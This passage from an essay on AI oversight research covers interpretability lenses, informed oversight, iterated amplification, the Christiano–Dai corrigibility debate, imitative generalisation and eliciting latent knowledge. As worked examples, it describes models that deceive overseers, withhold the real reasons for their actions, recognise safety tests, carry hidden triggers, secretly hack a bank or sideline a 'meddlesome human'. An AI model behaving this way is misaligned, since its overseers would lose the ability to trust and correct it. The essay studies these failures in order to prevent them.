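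Averaging over many texts matters because a vector may affect the next word in a single text for reasons specific to that text. With averaging, the lens picks out words that the vector generally makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers. As it did so, the lens ranked words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" highly, along with "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the request nor the reply. In a model trained to write malicious code, the highly ranked words included "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had recognised the test. Suppressing the representations of these words sometimes made the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not.

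These words also seem to matter for the model's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the activations they can build by combining a few of the vectors that the lens associates with words. When they suppressed the J-space, a model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it didn't write down.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in its J-space, and removing those representations undid most of the improvement. This is the best evidence so far that a model's unwritten reasoning uses some of the same representations as its statements. Unlike the shoppers' reasons in the stocking study, the concepts the model was ready to express affected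 its behaviour.

Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache to comment on the work, and they wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had helped develop the theory that inspired the work. In that theory, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. They discussed the work with one of the researchers over several weeks, and Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny is useful but is not an independent replication.

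### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space has a limited capacity and that most of the features a model represents lie outside it, in a much larger volume of processing that the model can't report. An overseer who read every word the lens produced would therefore miss most of what the network represents, though perhaps a smaller share of its deliberate reasoning.

The basic lens finds only concepts that match a single token in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers have extended it to some phrases. It also ranks words for any vector, so if a language model had a concept as unfamiliar as AlphaZero's, the lens would still list English words for it, and a reader might not realise that none of them fitted. The readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the final layers they mainly show the next word the model will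 write.

Even an accurate list of words doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other. "Secretly" and "trick" could mean that the model plans to trick the user, that it suspects the user of tricking it, or that it is reading about a magician. An overseer would have to use the surrounding text, or change the activations and observe the effect, to find out which.

But people may still be able to put features outside the J-space into words. Researchers have found features that track a word's part of speech or the number of characters in a line. A model may be unable to report such a count, but a researcher who has found the feature can easily describe it in English. So people aren't limited to the descriptions a model can give of its own activations. The harder cases are features that work like a translator's sense that a phrase is wrong. Nobody yet has a short description of these.

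## What goes wrong with amplification if language is not universal

In amplification, an agent uses the overseer's ratings to learn what people want. But the agent may choose between actions using a feature that nobody can describe, such as a sense that a phrase is wrong. The overseer then has to rate the actions without knowing about the feature, so she may reward the wrong action.

### Rating two letters

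*Informed oversight* is the problem of rating an agent that may know things its overseer doesn't. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, gives a condition under which the ratings work. Let U(*y*) be the real value of an action *y*, and B(*y*) the reward the overseer gives it. From the agent's viewpoint, maximising the reward is the same as maximising the real value if B(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of U(*y*). Roughly, this means the agent knows nothing that would let it predict the overseer's mistakes.

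An overseer can be smarter than the agent and still not meet this condition. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent has to write an original story and copies one from a book. An overseer who can't search every book may give the story a high rating.

If the overseer knows everything the agent knows, a short argument supports trusting her ratings. Suppose the agent always picks the action with the higher rating, and it picks *a*₁ over *a*₂.

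1. The overseer rates each action at her estimate of its value, r(*a*) = 𝔼[U(*a*)].
2. The agent picked *a*₁, so r(*a*₁) is higher than r(*a*₂).
3. The overseer therefore believes that *a*₁ is better.
4. Her beliefs dominate the agent's, so nothing we could learn about the agent's beliefs would make us disagree with her. We should also believe that *a*₁ is better.

Now suppose a government in a border dispute asks the agent to draft a letter to the neighbouring country. Draft *a*₁ is slightly clearer than *a*₂, but it sounds condescending. The agent has learned from millions of letters to predict that *a*₁ will cause offence. The effect comes from the choice of words across the whole letter, and nobody can state it as a rule or find it in a short extract. Clarity is worth 7 points in *a*₁ and 6 in *a*₂, but the tone of *a*₁ lowers its value by 5. The real values are 2 and 6. The overseer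 misses the tone and rates the drafts at 7 and 6, so the agent learns to choose *a*₁.

The overseer believes that *a*₁ is better, so the first three steps still hold. The last step fails, because anyone who learned what the agent predicts would prefer *a*₂. A cautious overseer who knows that letters sometimes cause offence might take a point off every draft. The ratings would then be 6 and 5, and the agent would still make the same choice.

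The harm this does depends on how the hidden feature relates to the features she can rate. If clear letters are no more likely to offend than unclear ones, the clearest of a thousand drafts will on average have an ordinary tone. The overseer misses a chance to improve the letters, but training doesn't make them worse. If bluntness makes letters clearer, though, the clearest draft will probably be one of the most offensive, and choosing from a million drafts will be worse than choosing from a thousand.

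### How the error spreads

The case for iterated amplification is an argument by induction. If the agent Aₙ is trying to do what the user wants, a person helped by copies of Aₙ should be trying to do so too. If this group also knows everything the next agent, Aₙ₊₁, knows, the group's ratings will reward what the user wants, so Aₙ₊₁ should also try to do what the user wants. We can repeat the argument for as many rounds as we like, starting with a person we trust.

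Christiano grants that a huge organisation of aligned agents can be unaligned, so even the claim that the group is aligned needs an argument. If language isn't universal, the claim about what the group knows can also fail. The table uses invented numbers to continue the example of the letters.

| Round | Overseer's rating | Cost of tone | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| **2** | 8 | 3 | 5 |
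| **3** | 9 | 6 | 3 |

In the first round, a person reads whole letters and sometimes notices a bad tone, though she can't say what is wrong. In the second, the letters are longer, so she asks copies of A₁ to rate them paragraph by paragraph. These copies learned from ratings that barely reflected tone, so their own ratings barely reflect it either. In the third, she asks A₂ for a list of what makes a good letter and rates drafts against it. Tone isn't on the list, and she no longer reads whole letters. The ratings have risen every round, so the developers think training is going well.

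The fault can cause trouble even if only one round introduces it, because all later agents learn from overseers who rely on it. If each round independently has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, the chance of at least one within ten rounds is about 40%.

Christiano has proposed that HCH could check its own work for harmful computations. Suppose a computation turns harmful with probability ε, and checking it takes *k* times as much work, so each check fails with probability *k*ε. If the group checks three times and takes a majority vote, the chance that a harmful computation gets through is roughly *k*²ε². With ε at one in a million and *k* at 10, this is one in ten billion. But the calculation assumes the group can recognise the harm. If the harm depends on something the group can't express, all three checks will miss it.

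Evidence from outside the process could still reveal the fault. If the neighbouring country breaks off talks after every letter, the group can investigate and may discover the problem with tone. Outside evidence is much less likely to help with economic policy, where feedback is slow and unclear.

### What the overseer loses

The consequences depend on which claim about language is false and on what the overseer does when she can't follow an argument. In Christiano's example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the results are good, or she can reject it because she doesn't understand it. If she always rejects such proposals, she permanently gives up a large range of things the AI could do. If expressibility fails and she rejects whatever she can't follow, her AI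 will be less capable but not deceptive.

That loss might be acceptable if everybody made the same choice. A failure of efficiency causes a similar problem, because a developer who puts all the reasoning into words may need far more computing power than a rival who doesn't. Christiano compares people who rely only on what they can check to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured numbers. The company would use up everything it didn't measure, including its code quality and its customers' goodwill. He worries that people who work this way would lose out to AI systems that take the whole situation into account.

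Christiano also sees an asymmetry that favours dangerous systems. To help people flourish, an AI has to judge how well things are really going for them, which is hard to measure. A dangerous AI only needs *some* measurable long-term goal that gaining influence would help it achieve. In an interview with Daniel Filan, he describes his default picture of how humanity might lose control in this way. He compares people to someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but finds that nothing ever happens and can't work out whom to hold responsible.

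If the overseer approves work she can't check, any errors in it go undetected. This can happen even if nobody is dishonest. The agent that drafted the letters may have learned to write what its overseers reward.

If access fails, an agent can also deceive the overseer by giving a good reason for an action and leaving out the reason that determined its choice. To discourage this, Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers rewarding the agent with the overseer's rating of its action plus a bonus for an informative explanation. But a good explanation can lower the rating. If the explanation "I copied this story" earns a bonus of 2 points but lowers the rating by 8, the agent does better by withholding it.

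*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a way for an overseer to deter bad behaviour even if she rarely catches it. The proposal requires only a method that detects a forbidden action with some probability above zero, and a penalty that is larger the smaller this probability is. Suppose that copying a story gains an agent 1 point and she catches one copied story in a thousand. With a penalty of 2,000 points, the agent loses 1 point on average each time it copies. This helps with features that are hard to find, but no penalty works if no available check responds to the feature at all, because the chance of detection is then zero.

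A universal overseer wouldn't solve every problem with deception either. An agent might behave well until it learns that someone has factored a certain very large number, and then act against its users. During training it may have no belief about what it will do in that situation, so the overseer would have no such belief to know about. Christiano proposes searching for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably, using tools to inspect its internals.

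### An overseer who sees too little

Overseers could avoid some of these failures by looking at more information at once, but Christiano wanted to keep their inputs small to protect them from manipulation. Dai argued that this protection would make an overseer bad at her job.

Dai wrote that when he tries to be corrigible, he forms a picture of the user from what he knows about that person and about people in general, and uses it to work out what a request means. Then he looks for a course of action that satisfies the request, respects the user's values and keeps the user in control. Like a translator, he can't explain most of the knowledge he uses to do this. An impoverished overseer who sees only fragments of the request couldn't use such knowledge, so she would take requests too literally. She also wouldn't realise that she was misreading them, because people with a shallow grasp of a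 language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. The result, in Dai's example, could be an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into a bank, without knowing that the user would object.

Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence, not of corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hacking *because* it expected the user to correct it. He wants a small core for reasoning that never leads the group to work against the user's control. The group could start out poor at understanding users and noticing ambiguity, and improve at both as it grew. He also thought that an AI could learn fairly easily not to hack banks, and that a mistake of this size wouldn't stop people from correcting its course.

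Dai conceded that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and he added a note to his original argument. He had no strong intuition about whether a small core could be corrigible if the term doesn't include understanding users about as well as a typical person does. Christiano called Dai's argument a reasonable response to what Christiano had published, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his current best guess. He agreed that a small core couldn't reliably detect ambiguities, and admitted that he had no precise definition of corrigibility and didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He later added a note to his proposal for protecting overseers, saying it was now clear that meta-execution couldn't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

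Christiano's narrower definition makes his position easier to defend, but it still requires understanding. He says that an agent whose plan includes making sure a "meddlesome human" can't stop it should notice that this step is bad. Anyone would notice if the step were described that way, but it might instead be described as "move all payments to the faster system", and only someone who knows the whole organisation would realise that the new system can't cancel payments. A worker who sees only this step could approve it with good intentions and still take control away from the user.

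They also disagreed about the period before the group becomes competent. Dai argued that an AI that understands users much less well than a human assistant must either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than the assistant would. Christiano thought understanding users was only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also doubted that a human-level AI would be worse at understanding users, since he expected this ability to depend mainly on the trained model's capacity and how the model was used.

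### Learning from outside sources

Christiano hopes the group can relearn its lost skills, such as translation, from outside sources, including human experts. The agent could store what it learned internally, not necessarily in words.

Dai objected that the small workers would contribute little except the ability to carry out literal instructions, so he couldn't see the advantage over training an ordinary machine-learning system on the same sources. He also objected that the outside experts would be as vulnerable as the overseer. The AI might accidentally manipulate an expert by asking her long, detailed questions, and then learn from her corrupted answers, but if it asks only short questions, it will miss the knowledge she can apply only to whole problems.

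So this remedy mostly moves the assumption elsewhere. Christiano acknowledges that learning from outside sources trades benefits against risks, and that he hasn't eliminated the problem but may have isolated it from the agent's training. That could be worthwhile, since developers can vet a library of old translations more carefully than a stream of new messages from a powerful AI. But if the agent learns from the library a skill that nobody can put into words, the overseer still has to rate the agent's work.

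### Pictures, code and demonstrations

Overseers can use more than text. A photograph shows what a husky looks like better than a paragraph does, and a voice recording conveys sarcasm that a transcript may lose. People can run a program to see what it does even if they can't follow the code, and the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves improved without any written explanation.

Such materials remove the need to put everything into words, but people must still be able to understand what they are shown. Pictures work well because human vision is so good. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes points out that it is much less clear how to help someone understand instructions about protein folding. Richer materials may also weaken the protection that small inputs were meant to give, since a video leaves more room for manipulation than a ten-word question.

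A neural network with written labels on its parts is a more ambitious substitute for text. Barnes asks us to imagine a blind person who has to identify dogs in photographs. With only text, the person would need extremely long instructions for turning the brightness of each pixel into edges and shapes. With a network whose parts were labelled "floppy ears" and "fluffy coat", the person would only have to reason about ears and coats. Nobody would have to explain in words how to recognize ears, but people would have to trust that the labels were right.

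### Imitative generalisation

Barnes's main subject is imitative generalisation, a way to use machine learning without relying on a machine's own guesses about unfamiliar cases. Suppose that people have labelled dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow, and they want to label new photographs in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. People would find it much more plausible that "husky" refers to a kind of dog. Imitative generalisation tries to use this human judgement.

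1. A computer searches for a text, *z*, that explains how to label the photographs, such as "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf."
2. People judge how plausible *z* is, and how likely each known label would be if *z* were true. Models learn to imitate these judgements, so that the computer can score many texts.
3. The computer picks the *z* with the highest value of log P(*z*) + Σ log P(label | photograph, *z*).
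4. People use this *z* to label some of the new photographs, and another model learns to imitate their labels.

The last model only has to imitate people on the kind of photograph it will be given, so it doesn't have to extend a rule from snow to grass. People do that themselves after reading *z*.

This works in the example because "looks quite like a wolf" is a good description. Suppose people consider it 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about snow. If both fit the known labels equally well, the computer chooses the description. But if huskies were hard to describe, people using the description might give each correct label a probability of only 90%, compared with 99% for the snow rule. Over 100 photographs, the snow rule would fit the labels better by a factor of (0.99/0.90)¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. That would make it nearly 14 times as probable as the description overall, so the computer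 would choose the snow rule. The method can therefore select a wrong idea that is easy to state over a right one that is hard to put into words.

Barnes says the biggest problem with using text is that some kinds of knowledge may not fit into natural language with reasonable efficiency. A text containing everything a vision model knows would be extremely long, and she hopes that amplification or debate could help people use it. That is a sensible way to deal with length, but both methods rely on the assumption they were supposed to help with, that language can express the knowledge efficiently enough. Labelled networks have their own version of the husky problem, because the label "husky detector" would fit the training photographs as well as "snow detector" would. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that this part of the network ignores ears and coats.

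A comment on *notes on learning the prior* says that, for the method to be safe, either the gap between what people can interpret and what the model uses must be smaller than the available safety margins, or developers must be able to restrict the model to knowledge that people can interpret. Imitative generalisation therefore moves the assumption from the model's reasoning to the text *z*. This is still some progress, since people can look at *z* before using it.

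### Information that feedback doesn't reach

Some knowledge is easy to put into words but hard to obtain from a model. Christiano calls information *accessible* if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gives correct checkable answers also provides it. For example, people can check a model's forecast of what Alice will say next. To forecast well, the model may need a detailed representation of what she is thinking, but nobody can check that directly, and training the model to forecast doesn't train it to describe her thoughts in understandable terms. Those thoughts can therefore be inaccessible even when a short English sentence, such as "Alice is secretly unhappy", would express them.

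Developers could train the model to describe Alice's thoughts plausibly and consistently. But the model might then learn to answer every question with whatever it predicts the person training it will like best.

Christiano concluded that amplification and debate probably can't solve the whole problem alone, because they will eventually run into knowledge that amplification never produces, so the distilled agent never learns to report it. He said he hadn't become more pessimistic about amplification and still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to start scaling up. But his conclusion means that a stronger group of overseers may not be enough, however well its members communicate.

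### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* starts from this difficulty. To illustrate the problem of tampered cameras, Christiano and colleagues describe an AI that guards a diamond in a vault using controls too complicated for people to follow. They want to add a "reporter" that uses the AI's representation of what happened to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

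The AI may represent the world in different terms from people. It could have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the *direct translator*, would find where the diamond is and work out which of these descriptions applies. A *human simulator* would instead report what a person would believe after watching the video.

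The human simulator behaves like the dishonest agent in Friedl and colleagues' theorem, and even perfectly correct feedback is not guaranteed to rule out that agent. If the people who provide the training answers ever make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores higher than the honest reporter.

Researchers have proposed many ways to favour the direct translator, and others have found counterexamples. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding a reporter whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes, because a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a dishonest reporter could use the state only as a source of randomness, to pick one of the situations a person might believe in after seeing the video, and then describe that situation. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing anything the state represents.

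A solution would remove the need for much of what amplification assumes about language. Nobody would have to put the AI's reasoning into words, and an overseer could ask about the diamond in plain English. The AI's concepts would still have to be mapped to ours, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which wrote the report, calls the core difficulty. If a person's concept corresponds to a simple function of the AI's variables, as with the position of the diamond, a good translator exists and the problem is finding it. If the AI's representation has no clear counterpart to a concept such as "consent", it isn't obvious what an honest answer would be.

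MATS, a research training programme, describes recent work on eliciting secret knowledge from language models that researchers built for this purpose. Such tests can show whether a method finds hidden information, but they only cover concepts that researchers can already state, as do tests for an activation oracle's blind spots.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

ARC now hopes to explain a network's behaviour without first translating its concepts into English. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes the organisation's plan to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do. Such an explanation is an analysis of a network's calculations that lets someone estimate the results without simply running the network many times. For example, researchers can give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a thousand mathematics problems and count how many it solves, but they can't yet predict that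 number by analysing how the model works.

The plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely because mathematicians and physicists have eventually found one in essentially every case. The second is that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network, and he gives this less than even odds. The explanations would be far too large for people to write, so automated training would have to find them.

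He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues had expected to make significant progress within a year, towards either a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard. He also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He writes that even people who are optimistic about methods for preventing malicious behaviour usually expect those methods to fail eventually, when people can't recognise such behaviour even after someone points it out. That would be a failure of checkability, and better translations of the AI's reasoning might not fix it.

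If ARC's plan works, people will mostly not need to read and check the reasoning, because software will use the explanation to make its estimates. People will still have to specify what they want to know, but that demands much less of language. For example, to estimate how often an agent's letters will cause offence, they would need to define offence but not describe the tone that causes it.
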